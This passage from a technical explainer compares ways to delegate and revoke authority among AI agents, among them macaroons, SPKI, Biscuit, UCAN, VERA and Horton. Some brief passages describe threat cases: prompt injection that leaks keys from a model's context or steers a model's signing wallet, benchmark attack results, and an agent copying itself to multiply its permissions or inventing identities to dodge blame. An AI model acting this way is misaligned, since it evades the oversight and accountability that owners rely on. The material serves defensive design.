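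4. The worker limits the token to one file and gives the formatting service all three caveats and s3.
5. The service sends this macaroon to the repository with its request. The repository looks up K, recomputes the signatures in order and compares the last one with s3. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

Each signature is the key for the next one, so a holder can always add a caveat. To remove the folder caveat, the worker would need s1, which it can't calculate from s2. If it deletes the caveat's text and sends s2 anyway, the repository computes s1 for the shortened list and refuses the request because s1 doesn't match s2. Adding a more generous caveat, such as one that allows every path, doesn't widen the worker's access because all the caveats must hold.

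The planner still has s1, so the folder caveat restrains the worker only as long as the planner keeps its own macaroon to itself.

Only the repository can verify the macaroon, because verification requires K. The formatting service can read the caveats, but it can't tell whether the signature is genuine except by trying the token. If the repository shared K with the service, the service could create macaroons with any caveats it liked, or none.

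Caveats can also fail to restrict operations that nobody had thought of. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a "delete" operation. Its old macaroons may not mention operations, so they would permit deletion. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that the service refuse the new operation to old macaroons, or that each macaroon include a caveat stating which version of the service it applies to.

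### Giving the planner an off switch

A caretaker that the planner runs for the worker stops working when the planner shuts down. A macaroon keeps working, but the planner has no switch for turning it off. Birgisson and colleagues offer one in the form of a third-party caveat, which requires the holder to obtain proof from another service. The planner could set up a small status service and restrict the worker's macaroon as follows:

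1. The planner creates a new key, R. It encrypts R together with the condition "the worker is still employed" so that only the status service can read them. It also encrypts R under s1, which the repository can recompute.
2. It adds both encrypted pieces to the macaroon as a caveat and extends the signature to cover them.
3. The worker sends the piece meant for the status service to that service. If the condition holds, the service returns a second macaroon, called a discharge, with a signature chain that starts from R. The service can add a caveat that makes the discharge expire after a minute.
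4. The worker combines the two signatures, which stops a dishonest server from using the discharge with another macaroon, and sends both macaroons to the repository. The repository recovers R and checks the discharge.

To dismiss the worker, the planner tells the status service to stop issuing discharges. The worker loses access when its last discharge expires, and so does the formatting service if it holds a macaroon derived from the worker's. The repository doesn't need a connection to the status service or information about who runs it. But the worker also loses access if the status service breaks down.

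If the repository keeps its root keys in a database, Ana can also ask it to delete K. This invalidates every macaroon that started from `m71`, including her own. As with caretakers, she can cut off the planner alone only if she set up each agent with its own identifier. Some services avoid the database by encrypting the root key inside the identifier, which leaves no record to delete.

If the repository bans s2 but checks only a macaroon's final signature, the worker can get around the ban by adding a harmless caveat, which changes the final signature. The repository has to compare every signature it recomputes during verification with its list of banned signatures.

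Macaroons take little computation to create and check. On a server that was already old in 2014, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds to compute one HMAC, compared with 458 microseconds to create an RSA signature, 27 to check one and 54,000 to generate a new key pair. Verifying a whole macaroon took 96 microseconds in Python and 359 in the Chrome browser. They write that macaroons have no real advantage over SPKI except efficiency and ease of adoption. However, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons, and describes the library that serves as the informal standard as quirky and not widely liked.

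### Reducing an SPKI chain

SPKI, which stands for Simple Public Key Infrastructure, uses a signed certificate for each grant. The delegator signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. As Ellison (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, explains, the verifier turns each certificate into five fields: the issuer (I), the subject who receives the authority (S), whether the subject may delegate it (D), the authorisation (A) and the validity dates (V). It then combines neighbouring certificates with one rule:

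(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

The rule applies only if D₁ is true, both intersections succeed, and S₁ = I₂, meaning that whoever received the first grant made the second. To intersect the dates, the verifier takes the later start and the earlier end. The reduction fails if this start is after this end.

Suppose Ana lets the planner read and write throughout October, and the planner hires the worker on 20 October with a certificate that promises too much:

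| | Issuer | Subject | May delegate | Rights | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's certificate | Ana | Planner | Yes | Read and write, whole repository | 1 to 31 October |
| Planner's certificate | Planner | Worker | No | Read, write and delete, `docs/` only | 20 October to 10 November |
| Result | Ana | Worker | No | Read and write, `docs/` only | 20 to 31 October |

The planner can sign a certificate that includes deletion and is valid into November, but the reduction removes both additions. The result also has "no" in its delegation field, so if the worker signs a certificate for the formatting service, the repository will reject the longer chain. The worker can still make changes on the service's behalf, as the FORTRAN compiler did for its customers.

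SPKI writes rights as lists, and adding elements to a list always narrows the right. The list `(ftp ftp.clark.net)` allows file transfers anywhere on one server, and `(ftp ftp.clark.net /pub/cme)` allows them in one directory, so their intersection is the second list. An application that follows this convention can narrow rights without special code. According to *A Note On SPKI's Authorisation Syntax*, a straightforward implementation needs time and memory that grow with the square of the input size, while a restricted version of the syntax allows decisions in nearly linear time.

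An ACL entry can be the first link in the chain. Ellison imagines a firewall that protects American military computers. With an ordinary ACL, it would need a huge list of people, plus more lists of who could edit which parts. With certificates, the firewall stores one entry, which lets the Secretary of Defense delegate access. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who do the same for theirs, down to someone of low rank who may use one protocol but not delegate that permission. The firewall can then be small enough to hold in one hand, but nobody can tell from its ACL who may pass through it.

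### Biscuit and UCAN

Biscuit combines a macaroon's growing list of restrictions with public-key signatures. According to its specification, a token begins with an "authority block" that contains the holder's rights, and each later block adds checks that a request must pass. The root key's owner signs the authority block along with a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the planner creates another key pair, uses the private key it received to sign its block and the new public key, and gives the worker only the newest private key. The worker can add a block with that key, but it can't remove the planner's block because it would need the earlier private key to sign a replacement.

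Anyone with the root public key can verify the chain, so the formatting service could check the worker's token before starting work, which it couldn't do with a macaroon. A holder can also seal the token so that nobody can add blocks, according to the documentation for Biscuit's Haskell library. Sealing prevents further narrowing, but anyone who gets a copy of the token can still use it.

UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Networks) uses a separate signed delegation for each step. Each delegation has an issuer and an audience, the party that receives the authority. Ana issues one to the planner, the planner issues one to the worker, and the worker issues one to the formatting service. The service sends all three with its signed request. The repository checks that each delegation's audience is the issuer of the next and that the last delegation's audience signed the request.

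### What Ana can read from a token

Suppose Ana finds the formatting service's token in the repository's log. What she learns depends on the format:

| Token | Who can verify the chain | What identifies a delegator |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Whoever has the root key | Nothing |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the root public key | Usually nothing, since the keys that sign added blocks are created for one use |
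| SPKI | Anyone who trusts the first issuer's public key | The delegator's public key |
| UCAN | Anyone who trusts the first issuer's public key | The delegator's issuer identifier |

Ana could see from a macaroon that somebody had limited the token to `docs/` and then to one file. She couldn't see that the planner added the first caveat and the worker the second, or even that two agents were involved. Birgisson and colleagues considered this a benefit, because a service could authorise a request without learning which user was behind it, but it is a serious gap for someone investigating a bad commit. OAuth, the usual framework for web access tokens, can record earlier actors in nested fields of a token, but the issuing server has to write them.

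Ana can tell who delegated access only if she knows whose keys appear in the chain. For privacy, Karp prefers to issue each certificate to a new key pair rather than to a well-known key. The planner would ask the worker for a public key, and the worker would create a key just for that grant. Ana could then see that two different keys had delegated access, but not who controlled either. Karp suggests that the worker could publish a commitment linking the temporary key to its well-known one, so that somebody could establish the link later.

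The formats also differ as evidence. The repository knows K and could have made any macaroon in its log itself, so the log alone can't convince an outsider that the planner delegated to the worker. Miller pointed out in Karp's discussion that public-key certificates can be used as proof to third parties, since only the holder of the private key could have signed them. The difference matters if Ana has a dispute with the company that runs the formatting service.

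None of the four formats lets an issuer list copies it has never seen. The planner might have given the same macaroon to ten workers. If three used it, the log contains three sets of identical tokens and no record of the other seven workers. With UCAN, Ana would see the delegations behind each request, but not delegations that nobody has used.

### Tying a token to its holder's key

A plain macaroon is a bearer token, so a thief can use it until it expires. To prevent this, an issuer can include a public key in the token and require each request to come with a signature from the matching private key. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a preprint from Accenture Labs, describes the usual check. The service sends the agent a random string, the agent signs it, and the service verifies the signature with the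 public key in the token. The string is new each time, so a thief can't reuse an old signature.

Birgisson and colleagues suggest a macaroon caveat that requires a message signed with a particular key. OAuth tokens have a standard field for such a key, `cnf`, and Madden notes that a macaroon caveat can carry it.

Binding a macaroon to a key makes delegation harder. If Ana adds a caveat that requires the planner's signature, the planner can't remove it before passing the macaroon to the worker, so the worker would need the planner to sign every request. In SPKI and UCAN, each certificate specifies the next holder's key, so the signature requirement passes to each new holder along with the authority. The planner must get the worker's public key from the worker before delegating, but it doesn't have to contact the repository.

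Key binding protects against a thief who finds the worker's token in a log file, but not against the worker itself, which can copy its private key or sign requests for somebody else. With AI agents, the key's location also matters, because anything in a language model's context, the text it works from, can leak if an attacker plants instructions there. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore put the keys in a "credential wallet", a separate program that signs on the agent's behalf and never reveals them. They argue that this makes it impossible to steal the keys through the context. An attacker who controls the model can still ask the wallet for a signature, so the wallet needs its own rules about what to sign. The remaining risks they list include signed credentials that pass through the model's context and a wallet that signs without checking whether the credential is still valid.

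### Withdrawing one link

Mark Miller calls revocation "temporal attenuation" in Karp (2026), *Delegation technologies*, a discussion of options for AI agents. Another participant, Chris Hibbert, replied that in several capability systems he had used, attenuation was trivial but revocation took work. Likewise, the planner can narrow a token on its own machine, but a revocation has no effect until it reaches the repository. Subramanian and Sengupta conclude that if a service validates tokens entirely offline, revocation is extremely hard or even impossible. Besides letting tokens expire quickly, they suggest getting revocations to the service by checking the whole chain or using an accumulator. Many systems instead distribute lists of revoked identifiers.

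#### Checking every ancestor

Each token can contain a reference to its parent, and the repository can follow these references back to Ana, checking at each step whether the grant still stands. If Ana revokes the planner's grant, the next requests from the worker and the formatting service fail. The planner can also revoke the worker's grant without affecting the grants above it. Subramanian and Sengupta warn that these checks take longer as the chain gets deeper. If each lookup takes 30 milliseconds and returns only the next parent, a chain of three grants adds 90 milliseconds to every request. Checking three RSA signatures took about 81 microseconds at the 2014 speeds, so the lookups would account for almost all of the delay.

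*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), a preprint, avoids remote lookups by sending every tool call through one gateway. The gateway starts with the token presented and works up to the one that the policy engine issued. At every step it checks the signature, whether the grant stayed within its parent's limits and whether it has been revoked. It never reuses the result of an earlier check. The approach assumes that tools can be reached only through the gateway.

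#### Distributing revoked identifiers

The repository can instead keep a copy of a list of revoked grants and check each chain against it. Biscuit gives every block its own revocation identifier for this purpose. According to the Rust library's documentation on Docs.rs, the identifier is the block's signature. If Ana lists the identifier of the planner's block, the repository refuses the planner's token and everything derived from it. If she lists only the worker's, the planner keeps its access. Two tokens with identical contents have different identifiers, so she can revoke one and leave the other. But she can list only identifiers she knows, and she may not learn the worker's until the repository logs a request with its token. Biscuit's project description leaves storing and distributing the list to whoever deploys Biscuit.

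In UCAN, any earlier delegator in a chain can revoke a later delegation by sending a signed message. Ana could revoke the worker's delegation to the formatting service even though she didn't issue it. Under UCAN's revocation specification, this affects only chains that also contain a particular other delegation, so the worker's delegation may remain valid when the worker's authority comes from someone else.

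UCAN and SPKI make opposite choices when a verifier can't get current revocation information. UCAN's designers wanted tokens to work on disconnected computers, so the repository accepts a chain unless it has received a revocation. They call revocation the last line of defence and prefer expiry dates. Ellison considered acceptance by default unsafe, because an attacker who blocks new revocation lists from reaching the verifier can keep a revoked certificate in use. Under SPKI's rules, a certificate that uses a revocation list is invalid without a current one. Each list has fixed dates, and a new list can't take effect before the old one ends. If Ana issues a list at 10:00 that lasts until 11:00 and discovers the problem at 10:05, the repository may accept the planner for another 55 minutes.

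Ellison advises setting the interval between lists by estimating the losses that a false statement could cause before the next one. For an issuer who can't tolerate any delay, SPKI offers a one-time check. The verifier sends a random number to a status service, which returns it in a signed answer valid for that decision only. Ellison also reports an objection from the cryptographer Ron Rivest, who thought the party accepting a certificate should decide how recent the evidence must be, because in business that party usually takes the risk. Ellison thought the idea deserved further consideration but did not build it into SPKI.

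Two small projects show the compromises developers now make. Legant publishes a signed list of revoked tokens, which services download on a timer. If a service's copy gets too old, the service by default keeps accepting tokens until they expire. Ratify recommends that an API gateway refresh its list every 60 seconds and reject certificates once its copy is more than 300 seconds old. For robots and other devices that work offline, it allows a copy up to an hour old.

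#### Cryptographic accumulators

An accumulator compresses a set of valid grants into one short value. Each holder gets a witness, a number that proves its grant is in the set. In a classic version, the issuer assigns a different prime number to each grant. With three grants, p, q and r, it publishes

A = g^(p·q·r) mod N

where g and N are public but only the issuer knows the factors of N. The witness for the worker's grant, p, is w = g^(q·r) mod N. The repository raises w to the power p and checks that the result is A. To revoke p, the issuer publishes A′ = g^(q·r) mod N, and the worker's old proof no longer matches.

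The published value A stays the same size however many grants it covers, and the repository doesn't need a list of them. In *Non-Revocation Token*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft, Whitehead and Richter use a signed accumulator so that a holder can prove its credential had not been revoked at a given time, while preserving the holder's privacy. But each revocation changes A. Holders of q and r then need new witnesses even though their own grants weren't revoked, and a repository that uses yesterday's A will still accept the worker.

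Subramanian and Sengupta propose publishing an accumulator at a known address and including witnesses in the tokens. They acknowledge that the cryptography is complex to manage. The accumulator also makes offline delegation harder, because when the planner delegates to a new worker, somebody has to add that grant to the accumulator and produce a witness before the repository will accept it. If the planner has to contact Ana's accumulator to do this, it gains little over requesting a new token from the repository.

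### Tests of tokens for AI agents

Subramanian and Sengupta illustrate their design with agents that plan a trip, but report no measurements. A user gives a coordinator a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 of it. Airlines and hotels check that each grant is no larger than its parent. But the coordinator could give four agents $5,000 each, and every chain would pass. Limiting the total requires a shared record of spending, which separate services checking separate tokens don't have.

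The gateway in *AGENTCAP* can keep such records, and it checks how many calls each token has left. Its delegation rule is stricter than SPKI's in one way and less useful in another. A delegated token can't have a larger call budget or a later expiry than its parent, and its delegation depth must be lower, but its action and resource must stay the same. The planner therefore can't narrow a repository token to `docs/` for the worker, which would need a token for that folder from the policy engine.

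Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks), two benchmarks in which planted text tries to make an agent perform an attacker's action. The system reduced the number of successful attacks in every setting, and none succeeded with the model GPT-5.4. Each setting was run only once, so there is no estimate of chance variation. These benchmarks mostly test the policy engine's decision to issue a token. Suresh and Gao tested delegation separately in scenarios they designed themselves, and the system blocked every unauthorised action they tried.

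In *Agent Control Protocol*, another preprint, Fernandez (2026) requires an agent to prove that it has its token's private key and claims that revocation spreads down the delegation chain. The protocol took between 739 and 832 nanoseconds to make an admission decision, but that time covers scoring a request and gives little indication of how long it takes to check a long chain. Fernandez also ran 500 requests that were each valid on their own. A checker that judged each request separately approved all 500, while the protocol, which keeps a history, approved two without further review. A valid delegation chain would not have changed the first checker's result, because a chain doesn't record what its holder has already done.

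## Which agents lose access when one delegation is withdrawn

Checking a token's ancestors gives a clear answer when each grant has one parent, but Ana's worker has two parents, the planner and the release agent. If Ana withdraws the planner's right to use the worker, she may want the worker to stop altogether, which would also halt the release agent's job. Or she may want it to lose only what the planner gave it and continue under the release agent's grant.

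### Grants in databases

Database designers faced the same choice in the 1970s. In System R, an experimental IBM database, the creator of a table could let other users read or change it, and could include a "grant option" to let them pass those privileges on. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, defined revoking a grant as leaving the database as if that grant had never been made.

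If Ana's repository worked like this and she revoked the planner's access, the worker would lose the access the planner gave it, because without Ana's grant the planner would have had nothing to pass on. The release agent's grant to the worker would remain, because it would have succeeded anyway.

To apply the definition, the database has to find out which grants still have independent support. It can't just ask whether the planner has a grant from somebody else, because agents can grant access to each other in a circle. System R therefore records the time of every grant. When a user loses a privilege, the database deletes any grants that the user made before the earliest grant it still holds, and repeats this for each recipient. Here is an example with four grants, all of which include the grant option:

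1. At 9:00, Ana gives the planner access.
2. At 10:00, the planner gives the worker access.
3. At 11:00, the worker gives the planner access.
4. At 12:00, the planner gives the formatting service access.

Ana then revokes the 9:00 grant. The planner's earliest remaining grant dates from 11:00, so the database deletes the planner's 10:00 grant to the worker but for now keeps the 12:00 one. The worker's only remaining grant now dates from 12:00, so the database also deletes the worker's 11:00 grant to the planner. The planner then has no access, so the database deletes its 12:00 grant to the worker, who loses access as well.

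Revoking by timestamp can also remove access that still has a valid source. If the 11:00 grant had come from the release agent, the planner would keep its access after Ana's revocation, but the worker would still lose its access because the planner had granted it an hour before the release agent's grant. The planner could restore the worker's access immediately by granting it again.

Griffiths and Wade noticed that this makes the result depend on grants that the revoker can't see. Ana may have given the planner access only so that it could hire the worker. If someone else gave the planner the same access before it hired the worker, the worker keeps its access after Ana revokes her grant. Griffiths and Wade proposed optional labels. Ana labels her grant, the planner puts the same label on its grant to the worker, and revoking Ana's grant deletes both, even if the planner has the same access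 from someone else. Labeled grants work like Redell's capabilities, in which each copy comes from exactly one source.

SQL, the standard database language, has two keywords for revoking privileges. According to Actian's *Restrict versus Cascade*, CASCADE revokes a privilege and everything that depends on it, while RESTRICT blocks the revocation if other privileges depend on it. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a revocation without CASCADE fails if there are dependent privileges, as 2ndQuadrant's *REVOKE*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual page, explains. That failure is a useful warning to someone tidying up old permissions, but it would be a bad default for agents. The planner could block its own removal by delegating access to a worker, and would keep its access until someone repeated the command with CASCADE.

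*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a type of revocation that does not cascade. If several people have granted a user the same privilege, each of them generally has to revoke it before the user loses it, according to Vertica's *Privilege ownership chains*.

### Reachable before, minus reachable after

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for agents that drops the timestamps. Like Hagström and colleagues, they treat delegations as links in a graph, which they call edges. An agent has access if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as Ana. If G is the graph and e is the withdrawn edge, the agents that lose access are

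reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where reach(G) is the set of agents that a path connects to the starting point. An agent is in the result only if every path to it uses the withdrawn edge. A computer can work this out by searching the graph twice, once with the edge and once without it.

Ana's graph has five nodes and five edges:

```
Ana ──► planner ────────► worker ──► formatting service
Ana ──► release agent ──► worker
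```

| Ana's company withdraws | Who is still reachable from Ana | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Planner → worker | Planner, release agent, worker, formatting service | Nobody |
| Ana → planner | Release agent, worker, formatting service | Planner |
| Worker → formatting service | Planner, release agent, worker | Formatting service |
| Planner → worker and release agent → worker | Planner, release agent | Worker and formatting service |

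The calculation needs a separate graph for each permission. If the planner let the worker read and write but the release agent let it only read, withdrawing the planner's grant ends write access for both the worker and the formatting service, but nobody loses read access. A system that kept a single graph for access to the folder would leave the worker with write access that nobody still grants it.

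The rule also depends on the worker still being trustworthy. If the planner gave it malicious instructions, the worker may keep following them, using the access the release agent granted it. Ana can prevent this by withdrawing both grants to the worker, but this would interrupt the release.

### Cascades that cut too much or too little

A simpler system uses a whole-subtree cascade, which revokes everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation. When the planner loses the right to use the worker, the cascade cuts off the worker and the formatting service, although the release agent still authorises both. The cascade revokes too much only when agents share helpers, so it gives the same result as VERA's rule in a delegation tree, where every agent has only one parent.

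A cascade can also stop too early. If the release agent had never hired the worker, withdrawing the planner's grant should cut off both the worker and the formatting service. But the service belongs to another company, and Ana's system may be able to change only its own records. It then cuts off the worker but leaves the service's access in place, which is called under-revocation. Liu and colleagues give examples of existing systems with the same limit. Deleting a permission in Kubernetes, which manages programs on groups of servers, affects only one section of the system, and an OAuth token is revoked at the server that issued it.

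For the other company to act correctly, it has to know that its access depended on the planner. VERA obtains this information with signatures from both sides of a grant. The grantor's company signs the grant, and the recipient's company signs a list of all the grants that the recipient has accepted. After a withdrawal, Ana's company sends a notice that contains:

- the agents that lose access, with their signed lists of accepted grants;
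- for each agent that keeps access, one signed path from Ana that contains no revoked grant;
- a signed roster of every agent that had access beforehand.

The formatting company can check this without seeing the whole graph. The signed lists stop a dishonest sender from leaving out one of an agent's grants to make that agent look disconnected, and the roster stops the sender from leaving out an agent. In a graph of 2,000 agents, the prototype took about 2 milliseconds to work out who loses access and 464 milliseconds to check the proof, mostly because of the signatures.

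VERA still misses any program to which the worker simply copies a bearer token, because neither side signs a grant.

### Two withdrawals at once

The last row of the table shows an error that can occur when a system processes withdrawals separately. Withdrawing either the planner's or the release agent's grant to the worker removes nobody's access, but withdrawing both leaves the worker and the formatting service with no path. A system that calculates each result from the original graph and then combines them will miss this loss of access.

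The system can avoid the error by removing all the edges before it searches, or by updating the graph after each withdrawal. The risk is greatest when two servers process withdrawals at the same time, before either receives the other's update. This could easily happen in an emergency, when an administrator withdraws many grants at once.

Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four grants to the same agent, drawn from 200 random graphs of 80 agents. In about 21% of the sets, combining the results of withdrawing each grant separately missed at least one agent that would lose access if all the grants were withdrawn together. They chose sets in which this error was likely, so the figure does not predict how often it would occur in practice.

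### The replay study

Liu and colleagues also tried the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting AI agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each and recorded a trace of every run, 500 in all. They extracted the calls between agents from each trace, turned them into signed delegations, and then replayed withdrawals on the resulting graphs.

| Method | Correct results in 1,960 single withdrawals | Shared agents kept, out of 320 |
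|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | 320 |
| Whole-subtree cascade | 35.7% | 0 |
| Cascade within one company | 49.0% | Not reported |

Cascading revocation within one company missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent at another company should have lost access. VERA's perfect score is less informative because Liu and colleagues used VERA's rule to define the correct result, so the score shows that their program implements the rule.

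The error rates of the cascades depend on the workflows, which Liu and colleagues chose. Thirteen of the 25 combinations had an agent with more than one parent. The 20 repeats were deterministic, so the 320 shared-agent cases amount to about 16 distinct ones, and the 1,960 withdrawals to about 98. Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from 47 graphs extracted from the code of 28 open-source LangGraph applications. Agents or steps with more than one parent appeared in 31 of the graphs, so sharing seems common. However, the graphs show the order in which steps can run, which does not always match who grants access to whom. Most also contained loops, and the researchers could replay withdrawals on only 18.

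No independent group has yet reported testing VERA on live withdrawals. The replays assume that every company has already received the notice, so they leave out the time when an agent keeps working because its server has not received it. *VERA* leaves delivery of the notice to another layer.

The rule is also wrong for some policies. It treats any one parent as sufficient to keep a worker running, which suits a worker that two agents authorized independently. If Ana's company requires both the planner and the release agent to approve the worker, withdrawing either approval should stop it, but VERA would keep it running. A policy that requires any two of three approvals would need yet another calculation.

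### Why the current access list is not enough

A list of current access can't replace a record of who granted access to whom, as Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth*. Suppose that in two companies Ana gave the planner access and the planner gave it to the worker, but in one of them Ana also gave the worker access directly. Both companies have the same list of who has access and the same list of who can reach whom through delegations. If Ana revokes the planner's access, the worker should keep access only in the company where Ana also granted it directly.

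The number of delegation histories that produce the same current access grows quickly with the length of the chain. In a chain of four agents below Ana, six extra grants could each skip one or more agents without changing who has access today. Any combination of the six may exist, so 64 different histories look the same. For any two of them, some later series of revocations would leave different agents entitled to access. The record needed to tell the histories apart can be small, since a chain of 100 agents has 4,950 possible extra grants, which a computer can store in about 620 bytes for each permission.

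Agents are poor at keeping these records themselves. Choi and colleagues had two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, take notes on grants and revocations as they happened, then asked whether a request was still allowed after one more revocation. The questions came in pairs whose histories required opposite answers, and a pair counted as correct only if the model got both right. Using their own notes, the models got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs correct. With an exact record short enough to fit the notes' length limit, they got 94 and 88. The histories were artificial and the study covered few models, but the results support keeping the record in a separate program that also checks each request.

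### Agents that copy, replace or restore themselves

Each name in a grant record is usually assumed to stand for one running program. This assumption fails for an agent that can edit its own code or start copies of itself. If the planner has permission to make 100 writes and starts two copies, each with the same permission, the copies can make 200 writes in total. If it replaces itself with a new version in two steps and crashes between them, both versions may be active.

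Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, treat each version as a new agent with its own identity, even if its code is identical to an earlier one. A program outside the agents' control keeps the records and checks every protected action. It applies four rules:

- **Copying.** If the planner has made 40 of its 100 writes, its copies share the remaining 60, and the original loses its access at the moment they receive theirs.
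- **Replacing.** One transaction ends the old version's access and starts the new version's, so a crash leaves exactly one of them active.
- **Restoring.** If the planner goes back to last week's code, it gets a new identity and only the writes it has left. It can't recover access that Ana has revoked.
- **Revoking.** Each version's record includes an identifier for each of its ancestors. When Ana revokes one, the program adds its identifier to a permanent list and refuses requests from every descendant.

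Ana doesn't have to find the copies. One that was offline during the revocation is refused when it next tries to act. If she wants to keep a descendant, it needs a new grant that doesn't derive from the revoked one. The protocol accepts such a grant only when no version in the group is still active, so keeping one copy can mean stopping the others.

Unlike the general design, the prototype doesn't let two active copies hold the same kind of permission, so a planner that splits in two to work faster could give write access to only one of them.

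Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on 32 cases of their own, and it gave the intended answer in all of them. A simplified cascade along delegation edges was right in 23 and failed on cases such as overlapping replacements, copied permissions and restored versions. Zhu and Wang wrote this cascade for the comparison, so its score does not measure VERA's performance. They also killed the program at 16 points during a replacement, and it always recovered with exactly one version active. The prototype does not verify who sends it commands, which a real deployment would have to do.

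The protocol allows each version only one parent, so it can't represent a worker that both the planner and the release agent hired. VERA allows several parents, but has no rule for dividing a budget among copies. Ana could avoid the gap by running a separate worker for each agent that hires one. Withdrawing the planner's grant would stop the planner's worker and any copies of it, while the release agent's worker continued. She would pay for two workers, and each would need its own identity and its own grant to the formatting service.

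## Recording who acted when agents pass authority on

Before Ana decides which grants to withdraw, she wants to know which agent wrote the bad line. ACL systems assume that each program acts for a user and tag every action with that user's identity, so the log shows whom to blame and whose access to suspend. A capability, however, works for whoever holds it, and the repository can check that it is genuine without identifying the sender. Critics therefore argued that capability systems could not record who was responsible for an action.

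Miller, Donnelley and Karp, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), accepted that nobody had yet refuted this criticism and that it had led some designers to avoid capabilities. They wanted to limit damage beforehand as well as suspend people who misuse their access, because suspension is enough only if the damage can be repaired. A wiki can let strangers edit its pages because they can't change the page history. If someone posts abuse, the owner restores the page and suspends that person. Capabilities help limit damage by keeping each user's authority narrow. Suspending people requires identities, which Miller, Donnelley and Karp added with a protocol called Horton.

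### A proxy and a stub for each pair

Horton runs between existing programs, which don't have to change. Suppose the planner, the worker and the repository belong to parties that don't trust one another. Horton gives each relationship two forwarders, a proxy on the side that sends requests and a stub on the side that receives them. The planner's proxy for the worker is labelled "worker", and the stub at the other end is labelled "planner". When the planner sends a job, the proxy logs that the worker is responsible for doing it, and the stub logs that the planner is responsible for asking. The planner can stop using the worker by switching off its "worker" proxies, and the worker can stop accepting the planner's requests by switching off its "planner" stubs.

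The planner has a similar proxy and stub for the repository. When it sends the worker a job that includes access to the repository, Horton introduces the two:

1. The planner's proxy for the worker finds the planner's repository proxy in the message. From this it gets the repository's identity and a reference to the repository's "planner" stub.
2. It asks that stub to create access for the worker, and supplies the worker's identity.
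3. The repository creates a new stub with the label "worker", wraps it so that the planner can't use it, and returns it.
4. The planner's proxy sends the wrapped stub to the worker with the job and the repository's identity.
5. The worker's stub unwraps it, builds a proxy with the label "repository" and gives that to the worker.

The repository can now log the worker's writes under the worker's name. It can also disable the worker's stub without disabling the planner's, which it couldn't do if both agents shared one caretaker.

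The planner could skip the introduction and share its own access to the repository with the worker, but the repository would then attribute the worker's actions to the planner. This gives the planner a reason to use the protocol only if it cares about being blamed. An AI agent may not, so the blame has to matter to the person or company that runs it.

### Gift wrapping

The wrapping in step 3 has to prevent two kinds of fraud. It uses a pair of objects for each party. Anyone can use the first, which represents the party's identity, to seal a box for that party. Only that party has the second, which opens the box. The pair works like a public and a private key.

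| What the repository returns | What a dishonest planner could do |
|---|---|
| The stub, unwrapped | Send requests through it, so that the repository blames the worker |
| The stub, sealed for the worker | Swap it for a fake stub, so that the worker blames the repository for the planner's bad service |
| A sealed function that delivers the stub | Neither |

The second method fails because anyone can seal a box for the worker, so the seal doesn't prove who packed it. The third makes the repository prove its identity before the worker accepts anything:

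1. The repository writes a function called `provide`, seals it for the worker and sends it through the planner.
2. The worker opens the box. It creates an empty variable and a function called `fill` that can put a value there.
3. The worker seals `fill` so that only the repository can open it, and passes the box to `provide`.
4. The real `provide` opens the box and calls `fill` with the new stub.

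If the planner had written its own `provide`, it couldn't have opened the worker's box. The variable would have stayed empty, so the worker wouldn't have received a fake stub and blamed the repository for it.

### What a Horton log cannot settle

The repository can't tell whether "worker" is a separate party. The planner could invent a second identity, introduce it and insert bad code under the new name. Miller, Donnelley and Karp say that the repository should blame the worker instead of the planner only if it learns that the two are independent. Ana may know this about agents she started herself, but she is less likely to know it about a helper that the planner started a minute ago. A planner that can create helpers freely can also get a new name whenever someone suspends the old one. It would be safer for the repository to hold the planner responsible for every helper it introduces until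 there is evidence that somebody else runs that helper.

The protocol also covers only introductions between parties that already have secure relationships. Somebody has to set up the first relationships, and if Ana connects a program to the repository under the wrong identity, every later introduction preserves the mistake.

Horton's logs are evidence for the party that keeps them, but not for anyone else. Its designers chose not to produce proof that would convince outsiders, and accepted that a party could record false data and fool itself. If the planner's log and the worker's log disagree about who asked for a change, Ana has two claims to compare. A chain of public-key signatures would be stronger evidence. Horton also needs the repository to take part in each introduction, which offline delegation does not. Miller, Donnelley and Karp built complete versions in Java and the programming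 language E, but they report no measurements or real deployments.

They do answer the original objection, since the protocol records identities without changing the capabilities underneath. ACL logs have gaps of their own, and Karp gave two examples in a 2026 talk to a W3C community group, according to the minutes, *CCG Atlantic Weekly 2026-01-27* (2026). In the first, Alice asks Bob's backup service to copy a file, and Bob's service uses Carol's copying service. If Alice names one of Bob's own files as the destination, the log shows only that Carol changed it. In the second, Alice asks a file's owner to add somebody to its ACL, and the log shows the owner making the change. The log could also record that Alice asked for it, but Karp had never heard of a system that did.

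### Subjects and actors in an OAuth token

In OAuth, an authorization server issues the tokens that programs send to other services. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, standardised a way for a program to trade one token for another and record who is acting for whom.

Suppose Ana's planner has a token that gives Ana as the subject, the person on whose behalf it acts, and the planner as the actor. It sends the worker a job along with this token. The worker sends the authorization server the planner's token as the "subject token" and a token for its own identity as the "actor token". If the server allows the exchange, it can issue a new token for the repository with these contents, leaving out the dates:

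```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
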